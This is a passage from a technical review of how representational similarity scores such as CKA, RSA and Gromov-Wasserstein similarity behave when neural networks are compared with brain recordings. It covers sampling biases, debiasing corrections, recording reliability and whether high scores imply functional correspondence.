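The factor $1/\lVert\hat K\rVert$, which contains the shrinkage caused by sampling, is the same for every model. Sampling can therefore affect the ranking of models only through the average over neurons, and for a random sample the expected value of that average is its value for the whole area. Sampling still delocalizes the eigenvectors, but in the numerator of CKA the changes in the eigenvalues offset the changes in the eigenvectors. CCA does not use the eigenvalues, so this offset does not occur.

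Kang and colleagues report that some models with lower raw scores in the V2 test had higher estimated scores. For CCA, this change in order could be a genuine correction. For CKA, dividing by a common factor can't change the order, so any reordering would have to come from chance differences in the sample or errors in the estimated overlaps.

A single recording can still produce the wrong CKA ranking by chance. Each neuron contributes the difference between its terms for the two models. If these differences have a mean across the area that is a fifth of their standard deviation, the wrong model ranks higher in about 14% of random samples of 30 neurons and about 2% of samples of 100. Researchers can estimate this risk from their data by computing the difference for each neuron, then the mean difference and its standard error.

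This argument applies only when the analyst compares every model with the same recording and uses all of each model's units. Subsampling the models can reverse their ranking, because each layer's score then shrinks by a different factor. Comparisons between brain areas have the same problem, because the areas differ in effective dimension and in the number of recorded neurons.

### Few stimuli raise the score

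Recording few neurons lowers CKA, but using few stimuli has the opposite effect. The expected CKA of two unrelated random populations approaches 1 when both have far more units than stimuli.

Because this floor depends on the number of units, brain regions of different sizes are hard to compare. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* uses three people's fMRI responses to 720 images, with an average of 997 voxels in V1 and 112 in the left fusiform face area. If these responses were pure noise, the expected CKA with an unrelated layer of 100,000 random activations would be 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. A researcher could mistake that difference for evidence that the layer resembles V1 more than the face area.

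Real responses vary along fewer dimensions than random numbers do, so their floor is lower. It has a simple formula. If we shuffle the stimuli in one system and average over all possible orders, its kernel matrix becomes the same as that of equally spaced stimuli, and the expected CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_K D_L}}{n-1} ,$$

where $D_K$ and $D_L$ are the measured effective dimensions of the two systems. If both are 10, the floor is 0.21 with 48 stimuli and 0.014 with 720.

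This helps explain why shuffled brain data kept almost the same uncorrected CKA score as the original data, since shuffling doesn't change the effective dimension. This explanation is simpler than the one the paper suggests, that uncorrected CKA detects a general pattern typical of brain responses.

Trial noise makes the problem worse and can reverse rankings even with unlimited neurons. Noise that is independent across stimuli adds to the diagonal of the brain's kernel matrix, which holds the product of each response with itself. Models with a high effective dimension have relatively large diagonals, so their scores rise most. Suppose a recording with 100 stimuli has equal signal and noise variance, and the signal has an effective dimension of 10. One model has a true CKA of 0.50 and an effective dimension of 5, while another has a true CKA of 0.45 and an effective dimension of 50. The expected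 uncorrected scores are about 0.50 for the first model and 0.59 for the second, which reverses their true order.

The usual remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the kernel matrices before centering, with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Each inner product in the CKA formula becomes

$$S(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right] .$$

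The last two terms do the centering without using any stimulus twice. Unrelated systems now score 0 on average, and individual scores can be negative.

On the fMRI data, the debiased scores were small, but they showed early visual areas matching early network layers and later areas matching later layers. Earlier studies had found this pattern with other methods, but uncorrected CKA had hidden it. In the data from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, debiased CKA found no match between 39 sensors and either of the two networks. Better preprocessing might reveal a match, according to the paper.

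### Correcting for neurons as well as stimuli

Debiased CKA does not correct for the number of neurons, although the fMRI paper recommends it for comparing systems of different sizes. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features*, point out that it removes the effect of size only when the true CKA is 0. Otherwise the score is still lower when fewer neurons are recorded.

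Their formulas show how the two biases combine. The table gives approximate expected scores for two populations with an effective dimension of 300, using 200 stimuli and 200 neurons from each:

| True CKA | Uncorrected | Debiased for stimuli | Corrected for stimuli and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The uncorrected score is nearly the same for identical geometries as for unrelated ones. Debiasing for stimuli corrects the score for unrelated geometries but moves the score for identical populations further from its true value, because the upward bias it removes had partly offset the downward bias.

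The additional correction changes only the denominator, where Chun and colleagues leave out the products of each neuron with itself:

$$S_C(X) = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{u\neq v} S(x_u x_u^\top,\, x_v x_v^\top) .$$

The corrected CKA is $S(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $S_C(X)\,S_C(Y)$. Unlike the method of Kang and colleagues, this correction requires no assumption about the shape of the spectrum, but it gives only an overall score and doesn't show which components match. When one recording is compared with several complete model layers, the correction raises all the debiased scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

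The correction matters more when comparing brain areas. In recordings from two macaques, the corrected CKA between the animals was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Scores between the brain and two convolutional networks were also lower for IT than for V1. But relative to the similarity between the two animals, the networks matched all three areas about equally well. The uncorrected and debiased scores could not show this reliably, because in V4 and IT they were still changing with the number of electrodes even when Chun and colleagues used all of them.

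Even the corrected score has a small bias, because it is a ratio of estimates. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and recommends the squared distance between the two average kernel matrices when an unbiased estimate is important. Unlike CKA, that distance depends on the overall scale of the responses, so researchers have to put both systems on a common scale first.

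### Why few neurons can be enough in one study and too few in another

The same formula applies to the small subsets that reproduced whole-population scores and to the recordings that underestimate model-brain scores. For 100 random neurons of equal strength, the expected CKA with the full area is 0.98 if the effective dimension is 5, but 0.50 if it is 300. The mouse experiments used at most 156 conditions, many of them similar, whereas the macaque studies used thousands of varied photographs. The brain area also matters. For the same photographs, Chun and colleagues found only a small sampling bias when comparing the networks with V1, but generally a large one with V4 and IT.

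Comparing larger and larger subsets of a recording with the full recording can't show whether enough neurons were recorded, because the score always reaches 1 when the subset includes all of them. Suppose an area has an effective dimension of 100, and a researcher records 100 random neurons of equal strength with a very large stimulus set. Eighty of those neurons would have a CKA of about 0.94 with all 100, but the CKA between the 100 neurons and the whole area would be only about 0.71. Comparing disjoint subsets, with the scores debiased for the finite number of stimuli, gives a better indication. Two halves of this recording would score about 0.34, which shows that many more neurons are needed.

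Trial noise also affects the two kinds of score differently, because a recording shares its noise with its subsets but not with a model. Removing same-neuron products also removes the bias from noise that is private to each neuron, but not from noise that many neurons share, such as noise caused by a change in alertness. *Centered Kernel Distance* removes the bias from shared noise by multiplying responses from two presentations of each stimulus. Chun and colleagues correct effective dimension for noise in the same way, and the method works whether the noise adds to responses or scales them.

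None of these corrections can fix a biased choice of neurons. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that electrodes may favor certain classes of neurons and that fMRI voxels average the activity of nearby cells. If a recording misses weakly active neurons, adding more neurons of the kind it does capture gives a more precise estimate of the wrong kernel matrix. The ranking argument also fails, because the expected average over recorded neurons no longer equals the area's value. A model that resembles the overrepresented neurons will score too high. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing recordings made with different methods or at different sites, or by including the sampling process in the model.

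### How reliable the recorded geometry is

Before comparing a recording with any model, a researcher can check whether the recording gives a consistent RDM. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, did this for 39 recording sessions from 10 mice, which covered many brain areas. The stimuli were pairs of visual patterns with different contrasts on the left and right. For each area, Raju drew 10 neurons, put two presentations of each stimulus in each half of the data, and computed the Spearman correlation between the RDMs of the two halves. The correlation averaged only 0.04 over 312 recordings.

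A split-half reliability of 0.04 severely limits any RSA score from such data. By the standard formula for combining two halves, the RDM from all four presentations would have a reliability of about 0.08. The expected correlation for even a perfect model would then be only about 0.28, the square root of 0.08. Most studies use more neurons and more trials, so 0.04 is not typical of published RDMs, but it shows how little of the geometry can be recovered from a very small recording.

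Comparing areas requires checking reliability with equal numbers of neurons and trials. With these matched, the average reliability was 0.08 in visual areas and 0.02 in hippocampal areas, but the differences between regions were not significant after correction for multiple tests. A lower model-brain score in one area may therefore reflect a less reliable recording rather than a worse model.

Responses also changed during a session. Raju compared early trials with late ones, then mixed the same trials so that each half contained both. Mixing raised the correlation by 0.027, which is large compared with an average of 0.04, and RDMs measured further apart in the session were less alike. Changes in alertness, adaptation or electrode position could all cause this. Researchers should therefore spread the presentations of each stimulus over the whole session, because if they show all the animals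 early and all the vehicles late, slow drift will look like a difference between categories.

This check splits the trials but uses the same neurons in both halves. A high value means that the representational geometry of those neurons is repeatable, but the neurons may still be unrepresentative of the area. Splitting the neurons as well as the trials tests both properties.

Trial noise is not the only source of uncertainty about which model is better, because a difference between two models may also not hold for new stimuli or new animals. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulated pairs of equally good models and tested them on stimuli sampled from a pool of 1,000. Tests that allowed for variation between subjects but not between stimuli found false differences in up to 60% of experiments, and adding subjects increased that rate.

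The paper's solution is a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on stimuli and subjects drawn with replacement from the original data. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. The corrected variance combines three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} .$$

In simulations, it was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Many macaque studies use two animals, which is too few to generalize to other animals, no matter how many neurons they record from each.

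The paper also tested which choices made it easier to tell mouse visual areas apart by their RDMs. More cells, more repetitions, more stimuli and more mice all helped. So did dividing each cell's responses by the standard deviation of its noise, and allowing for noise shared between cells brought a slight further gain. The paper calculated distances by multiplying the difference between two response patterns in one set of trials by the same difference in a separate set. Noise that is independent between the sets then averages to zero, whereas it inflates ordinary distances.

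For CKA-like measures, *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends bootstrapping over stimuli and neurons together, unless the two geometries are nearly identical, which makes the bootstrap unreliable. The paper's error bound depends on $1/n + 1/k$ when the model layer is complete. With $n = 2{,}000$ images and $k = 100$ neurons, this sum is 0.0105. Doubling the images reduces it only to 0.0103, while doubling the neurons reduces it to 0.0055. As a rough guide, an experimenter with thousands of images and a hundred neurons gains far more from recording more neurons than from showing more images.

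## Equal scores with different internal organization

More neurons and images make a similarity score more precise, but even an exact score does not show how the units produce the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that the neurons' tuning determines the geometry (given the noise), but different tunings can produce the same geometry. For example, rotating the unit axes changes the tuning curves but not the distances between response patterns.

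It follows mathematically that a high RSA or CKA score cannot prove *functional correspondence*, a match in how two systems produce their behavior, down to the roles of their units. Only experiments can show whether brains and trained networks score alike despite having differently organized units, and how much the organization must change before the scores drop. These experiments need a way to describe how a population is organized.

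### Mapping units by their responses

Bertram and colleagues use an *encoding manifold*, a map in which each point is a unit and units that respond alike lie close together. An RDM compares the rows of the response matrix, which are stimuli, whereas an encoding manifold compares its columns. Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

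1. Arrange the responses in a block with one axis for neurons, one for stimuli and one for time. Approximate the block as a sum of a few components, typically 8 to 17. Each component is a time course together with the stimuli that evoke it, and every neuron gets a weight of zero or more on each component.
2. Use these weights as the neuron's coordinates, and link neurons with similar weights in a graph. The algorithm adapts the size of the neighborhood to each part of the data.
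3. Compute new coordinates from the graph, so that two neurons lie close together if many short chains of links connect them.

In a simulated network whose neurons form a ring by preferred orientation, the method recovered the ring from the responses alone. In recordings from mouse retina, it separated the neurons into clusters. Within a cluster, the neurons responded to small regions of the visual field that fitted together like tiles, the hallmark of a single cell type. Neurons from V1 formed a continuum without clear gaps.

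Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, found continuous maps in V1 and in five higher visual areas, using the Allen recordings and a different set of stimuli. They call the maps continuous because they saw no separate clusters and response properties changed smoothly, but they did not test continuity rigorously. When they put 500 neurons from each of the six areas on one map, the areas mixed thoroughly. The method can therefore distinguish retina from cortex, but it hardly distinguishes one area of mouse visual cortex from another, and two populations with similar maps may still have different functions.

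In 2024, Dyballa and colleagues found that the maps of ResNet50 and VGG16, two networks trained to classify photographs, were unlike that of V1 and even more clustered than the retina's. Most clusters corresponded to a single feature map. The convolutional design alone explains much of this clustering, because gratings and flowing patterns look much the same everywhere, so units that apply the same filter at different positions must respond almost identically to them. Even so, the clustering is a real difference from V1, where response properties vary gradually.

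The same 2024 study examined two networks that earlier studies had reported as highly similar to mouse visual cortex: MouseNet, whose design follows mouse anatomy, and a version of AlexNet trained by contrastive learning. Both networks' maps had dense groups of units separated by sparse regions, which made them more like the retina's map than V1's. These are the most direct examples of published models that are highly similar to a brain area but organized differently. However, the similarity results and the maps come from separate studies, so they may not describe the same responses.

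*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), from the same group, describes a related mismatch in a network trained to predict mouse cortical activity. Some of the network's units stayed strongly active throughout a trial, regardless of the stimulus's direction or class, and the retina has no such neurons. But one part of the network had a smooth map that came closest to V1's.

Two neurons can be neighbors on an encoding manifold because they receive the same input, because they connect to similar neurons, or both, so the manifold is not a wiring diagram. The method is designed to ignore which direction of motion a neuron prefers. Its first step shifts the responses along the direction axis, so two neurons with the same kind of tuning count as alike even if one prefers leftward motion and the other rightward.

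### Comparing two maps

Two maps may contain different numbers of units, and no unit in one has a known partner in the other. Bertram and colleagues compare them with the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance. It looks for the matching that best preserves distances, so that units close together in one map have partners close together in the other. The matching can be soft, which means that one unit may divide its weight among several partners. If $C$ and $C'$ are the tables of distances within the two maps, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that matches unit $i$ with unit $j$, then

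$$\mathrm{GW} = \sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\bigl(C_{ii'}-C'_{jj'}\bigr)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}} .$$

To get a similarity for a subset, they divide by the distance between the full map and a map with all its points in one place:

$$\mathrm{GW\ similarity} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{GW}(\text{subset},\text{full})}{\mathrm{GW}(\text{full},\text{single point})} .$$

Suppose a map has four neurons on a line, two at position 0 and two at position 1. A subset with one neuron from each position has a GW similarity of 1, because each neuron can represent both neurons at its position. A subset with both neurons from the same position has a similarity of 0, because the distance between them is zero.

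GW similarity and RSA are sensitive to opposite kinds of change. Rotating the unit axes preserves the RDM but can completely rearrange the map. If the stimuli were reshuffled the same way for every unit, so that each responded to dogs as it used to respond to trucks, for example, the RDM would change but the distances between units, and therefore the map, would stay the same. *Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (2025) states the general property that the GW distance is unchanged by any transformation that preserves distances within a space.

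Two populations can therefore have a GW similarity of 1 even though their units respond to different things. Bertram and colleagues reason that if the neurons of two systems can be matched by their positions on the maps, the systems implement similar internal functions. The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares the shape of the organization but not what the units respond to.

### Spread-out and packed samples

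To test whether similarity scores depend on how a sample is distributed over the map, Bertram and colleagues used farthest point sampling, which picks neurons one after another, each as far as possible from those already picked. Each sample consisted of these seed neurons and their nearest neighbors. A spread-out sample had 50 seeds with one neighbor each, and a packed sample had 10 seeds with nine neighbors each, so both contained 100 neurons. They came from the same population and had to reproduce its full geometry.

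Of the 17 datasets, twelve came from mice (retina, V1, and five Allen areas, each recorded with both gratings and a movie). The other five came from artificial networks: the foundation network trained on mouse cortex; Flyvision, a model built on the measured wiring of the fly's visual system; R(2+1)D, a video classifier; a vision transformer (ViT); and Raptor, a transformer model whose successive layers took the place of time steps. The table gives mean part-whole scores over five runs.

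| Dataset | RSA, spread out | RSA, packed | CKA, spread out | CKA, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| V1, gratings and flow | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Five Allen areas, gratings | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Five Allen areas, movie | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Foundation network | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Flyvision | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
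| R(2+1)D | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ViT | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Raptor | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

In the mouse data, the two kinds of sample differed by at most 0.03 in CKA and 0.06 in RSA, and where RSA differed most, the packed sample scored higher. Results varied more across the artificial networks. Packing the sample lowered the foundation network's RSA score from 0.88 to 0.75 and its CKA from 0.94 to 0.85, but raised the ViT's CKA from 0.85 to 0.96. In Raptor, neither kind of sample reproduced the full geometry well. Bertram and colleagues overstate the similarity when they write that the artificial networks show the same pattern as the brain data.

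They also describe the scores on all eight metrics as near ceiling in nearly all systems, but this description fits the less familiar metrics poorly. For the Allen gratings, dynamical similarity analysis gave scores from 0.33 to 0.88. In V1, the nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy was 0.80 for spread-out samples and 0.20 for packed ones, but the standard deviation was 0.40 in both cases, which is too large to support a conclusion either way.

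GW similarity was significantly higher for the spread-out samples in every setting. This result was almost guaranteed, because the sampling rule and the similarity measure use the same map. It confirms that the measure is sensitive to coverage, but it is not independent evidence that coverage matters for what the population does.

One possible explanation for the similar RSA and CKA scores in the mouse data, which doesn't require a difference in function, is low effective dimension. If the ten neurons in each packed group were exact copies, the sample would carry only as much information as ten different neurons. Ten random neurons of equal strength have an expected part-whole CKA of 0.91 when the effective dimension is 3, and 0.73 when it is 10. The packed samples from mice scored at least 0.90, about what we would expect from a population with a few dominant dimensions.

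The other explanation is that neighbors on the map differ in preferred direction, which affects the RDM but isn't used to build the map. Ten neighbors could together prefer all eight directions of the moving stimuli, so a packed group could contain much of the variety that RSA and CKA measure. Repeating the experiment on maps that include preferred direction would show how much this contributes.

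The five movie datasets, where both samples scored highest, are weak evidence about organization, since neurons may be neighbors on those maps because they respond to the same corner of the screen. In their 2026 paper, Dyballa and colleagues left natural scenes out of their maps because each neuron responds to its own small part of the image and so effectively sees a different stimulus. They write that aligning the same scene across all neurons "would not be feasible". Two of them, Dyballa and Zucker, also co-wrote the sampling study, which built maps from the movie responses.

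A random sample of 100 neurons would have been a useful third condition. Farthest point sampling gives sparse regions of the map as much weight as crowded ones, whereas the full kernel matrix counts each neuron once. A spread-out sample can therefore misrepresent the population too, which may be why it sometimes scored lower than the packed sample.

### Networks trained to form clusters

To compare different systems rather than two samples from one population, Bertram and colleagues trained small three-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of about 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra term in the training objective (the clustering loss), which pulled each hidden unit toward a template that responds to a single digit. The clustering loss turned a continuous encoding manifold into one with a separate arm for each digit.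 The networks of each kind had different random seeds, and nearly all of the 40 classified about 98.5% of new images correctly.

| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| GW similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The values for ordinary training are below 1, presumably because they compare networks that started from different random weights. If so, the clustered networks were as similar to ordinary networks, by RSA and CKA, as ordinary networks are to one another. Only GW similarity separated the two groups, and the gap was many times larger than its standard error of 0.022.

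This is the best evidence that the dissociation can occur in trained networks with almost no drop in accuracy, but it does not show how often the dissociation occurs. Ordinary networks, trained without a special loss, were similar to one another in both geometry (high RSA scores) and organization (high GW similarity). But these networks, unlike a model and a brain, shared an architecture, a task and a training method.

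The scores were also not fully insensitive to clustering. Bertram and colleagues varied the strength of the extra loss and compared each network with the ordinary one:

| Loss strength | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | GW similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.466 |
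| 50 | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.284 |

RSA and CKA fell steadily once the loss was strong enough to change the map substantially, though much more slowly than GW similarity. The paper sets the strongest loss aside because it harms performance, which in turn lowers the scores, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which can hardly explain a drop of 0.1 in RSA. The RSA score of 0.897 is also lower than the 0.958 between separately trained ordinary networks. Strong clustering therefore changed the geometry more than new starting weights do, while clustering at strength 10 did not.

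### Whether the clustered networks work differently

RSA's failure to detect the clustered networks' different-looking map would matter little if the networks differed in no other way, so Bertram and colleagues also measured how the networks use their units. For each digit and each of 800 hidden units, they multiplied the unit's activation by the gradient of that digit's output, which is how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. The product estimates the unit's contribution to recognizing the digit.

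Clustered networks relied on fewer units per digit and shared fewer of them between digits. The entropy of the contributions fell from 5.92 to 5.76. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to a drop from about 370 equally contributing units to about 315. The overlap in contributions between digits fell from 0.46 to 0.41. Overlap did not change significantly in the second convolutional layer.

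Assortativity measures whether units with similar connection weights also tend to prefer the same digit. It rose from 0.28 to 0.50 in the convolutional layer, but only from 0.077 to 0.086 among the 800 units. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network have "fundamentally different internal functional architectures". Apart from assortativity in the convolutional layer, however, the differences are modest. Some are also expected, since the loss rewards units for specializing in one digit.

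The evidence that the networks behave differently is thinner. On strongly blurred digits, ordinary networks classified 31.8% correctly and clustered networks 28.2%, a small difference that just reached significance. This result pools the three strongest levels of blur. Taken one at a time, no level from 2 up showed a significant difference:

| Blur | Ordinary training | Clustering loss | p-value |
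|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.621 | 0.610 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.256 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.216 | 0.204 | 0.70 |

Only level zero (sharp images) showed an individually significant difference, although the paper describes performance there as identical. The difference is just 0.3 percentage points, so it matters little.

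Even a large difference under blur would be hard to attribute to clustering. The extra loss changed how units are arranged, but it also sharpened each unit's tuning and gave the network a second objective while it learned the digits. Any of these changes could affect how well a network performs under blur. Separating their effects would require a control loss that sharpens tuning without grouping the units by digit, or one that pushes the units equally strongly toward a different arrangement.

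### Does saturation mean that the score misses most neurons?

Bertram and colleagues found that a few percent of the neurons can reproduce the score of all of them. They reason that either the neurons are highly redundant or most of them do things that the score does not capture. They argue that the neurons cannot be redundant, because if neurons were interchangeable, all subsets of the same size would score equally well. Instead, subsets that contribute most to the first principal component score far better than those that contribute least. They conclude that most neurons have distinct functions that RSA and CKA largely do not capture.

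Sampling theory already predicts saturation, because a kernel matrix is an average over units. The units outside a random sample contribute to that average just as much as the units inside it. If another random sample of the same size does equally well, it makes no sense to say that either one drives the score.

The argument against redundancy also treats redundant neurons as interchangeable, but subsets of equal size can score very differently even in a population that is almost entirely redundant. Suppose a population contains 100 copies of each of the three units in the four-picture example. Every unit then has 99 exact duplicates, and keeping one copy of each of the three would preserve both scores exactly. Yet 15 copies of unit A, which are 5% of the population, have a CKA of 0.97 with the whole, while 15 copies of unit C have a CKA of 0.19.

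Nanda and colleagues distinguish two properties in their definition of diffused redundancy. Redundancy means that features repeat across units, and diffusion means that the repetition is spread over the layer, so that many random subsets work. Neither property requires every subset to work, and choosing neurons from the two ends of a ranking is a good way to find subsets that don't.

Duplicate neurons can also be useful without changing the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy responses distinguish a stimulus from slightly different ones. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the population's Fisher information is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Cutting 1,139 retinal neurons to a representative 57 would then leave a twentieth of the information, and the smallest difference an ideal observer could detect would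 become about 4.5 times larger. If neurons share noise, the calculation is more complicated and the loss can be smaller. Extra copies also protect against the loss of individual cells.

RSA and CKA do not measure this loss of precision. Removing the same share of every kind of neuron shrinks all distances by a common factor, which changes neither score. So most neurons do contribute something that the scores don't measure, as Bertram and colleagues argue, but they may be making the same function more reliable rather than each performing a separate one.

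The retina shows how the stimuli can make neurons look more redundant than they are. Cells of one type respond almost identically to a pattern that fills the visual field, so they appear as near-copies on the map. But each responds to light in a different place, and removing most of them would leave gaps in the animal's vision. Showing small spots of light at many positions would reveal this difference without a new similarity measure, and the resulting RDM would take more neurons to reproduce.

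The argument is stronger for neurons that carry weak but distinct signals. Unit C carried most of the distinction between dog and cat, yet dropping it left the RSA score at 1. In the mouse recordings, the high-scoring first-component subsets came from a small region of the encoding manifold and left out many kinds of neurons. A subset can therefore have a high part-whole score without containing all the kinds of responses in the population. In the retina, such a subset can leave out most cell types.

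A direct test of whether the omitted neurons are redundant or distinct would be to fit a regression that predicts their responses from those of the subset, then score it on new stimuli. None of the eight metrics in the mouse experiments does this, so those experiments cannot show which of the two explanations applies to most neurons.

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that their MNIST experiment used one particular loss and a shallow network, so the result may not extend to deeper networks, other objectives or networks trained without such a loss. They also note that the evidence from brains is correlational, because nobody can rearrange the encoding manifold of a living animal, and that GW similarity still needs validation in more varied settings. Retina remained clustered and V1 continuous when they changed the sample size and the number of components, which is more reassuring about the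 map itself.

No one has yet tested whether higher GW similarity goes with more similar circuits. The comparisons so far were between subsets and their own populations, or between small networks that shared an architecture. Flyvision would allow a stricter test because its wiring is known. A researcher could alter its connections by controlled amounts and check whether GW similarity to the original falls as the changes get larger, and whether RSA and CKA fall too.

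## Judging a claim that a model matches a brain area

Papers that report a high similarity score often claim that a model "matches" a brain area. This can mean anything from "the model separates these pictures in much the same way as the area does" to "the model works the way the area does". A high score is far better evidence for the weaker claims in this range than for the stronger ones.

### What CKA implies about readouts

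A high CKA is evidence about information as well as geometry. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derived the score by asking what a downstream neuron could read from each system. The neuron tries to produce a target value for every stimulus from a weighted sum of the population's responses. The target might be +1 for the dog, −1 for the cat and 0 for everything else. If $z$ is the column of target values, the best weights $w$ maximize

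$$\frac{1}{n}\, z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term penalizes strong synapses. The solution gives each unit a weight equal to its covariance with the target, and the readout is $Kz/n$. Another system with kernel matrix $L$ produces $Lz/n$. If the targets are random, with equal variance and no correlation between stimuli, the average inner product of the two readouts is $\langle K, L\rangle/n^2$. Dividing by the root-mean-square lengths of the readouts gives exactly CKA.

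So CKA is an average over targets, and individual targets can do much worse. In the example of four pictures, units A and B have a CKA of 0.99 with all three units. If the target separates animals from vehicles, the two readouts are identical. If it separates the dog from the cat, the readouts (before dividing by $n$) are:

| | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three units | 4 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
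| A and B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The cosine between these readouts is only 0.76, and A and B put the dog and the cat on the same side of zero. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the target on which two systems agree least. With centered responses, that minimum is always zero or below, so computing the agreement for the distinctions a claim depends on is more useful.

The derivation also assumes a reader with random targets and a penalty on its weights. Random targets give "dog and truck against cat and car" the same importance as "animals against vehicles", though no animal would treat them as equally important. The penalty stops the reader from amplifying weak signals. Ridge regression can amplify them, and comparing ridge readouts leads to a different measure. A low CKA therefore shows only that a reader of this kind would get different signals from the two systems, not that information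 is missing.

Procrustes similarity is stricter. Harvey and colleagues proved that if two suitably normalized systems are close in Procrustes distance, their readouts are also close on average. The reverse holds only when the two kernel matrices differ along few dimensions. If they differ slightly along many dimensions, those differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while the average readouts still agree well.

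### Whether the best-scoring model is the right one

One way to test a method for comparing models with brains is to replace the brain with a network whose design the researcher knows. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six image classifiers: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They used each network in turn as the "brain", recording 3,000 units per layer, and compared how well all six models matched it. The model with the same architecture as the "brain" usually had different starting weights.

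With regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist with those scores would have reported evidence of recurrence. With CKA, the correct architecture always scored highest, though some wrong ones came close, and the correct architecture's lead grew when the recording included every unit.

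Han and colleagues then left the exact architecture out of the candidates and tested only whether the scores could distinguish convolution from attention, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. This test is closer to real neuroscience, where no candidate is an exact copy of the brain. The CKA scores of the two classes did not differ significantly for seven layers of ResNet34, seven of the transformer ViT-L/16 and one of VGG13.

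Those networks date from 2021 or earlier, and the simulated recordings had no noise. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise but used behavior instead of neural responses. Their data came from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices by reweighting and mixing its features. Each fitted model then generated artificial choices as variable as the human ones. For each set of artificial choices, they refitted all 20 models from scratch and compared how well the models predicted those choices.

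The model that had generated the choices should have won every time. It won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training trials, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Giving every model the same number of features did not help. The errors were also systematic, since a version of CLIP often won on data that other models had generated.

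Much of the problem came from the fitting, which can reshape each model's geometry until the original differences fade. Models whose geometry changed most under fitting generated choices that other models could predict almost as well, or better. Less flexible fitting identified the true model more accurately, although it made the predictions worse. This favors plain RSA and CKA, which involve no fitting, over regression and over RSA scores that include a fitted readout. Avitan and Golan caution that their figures come from behavioral data and can't be carried over to neural recordings. Their test was also easier than a real comparison in that the true model was always among the candidates.

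### High scores without the relevant information

Data can score close to 1 on similarity to a brain recording and still lack information the animal needs for its task. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to a recording from a monkey's brain. During this process, they trained a classifier to decode task variables from the artificial data.

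One recording came from the frontal eye field of a monkey that had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data reached a CKA near 1, but a classifier distinguished the color and motion contexts less accurately from the artificial data than from the real neurons. Across five recordings, no single score marked the point where the artificial data became as informative as the real data. For one prefrontal recording, the score at that point ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

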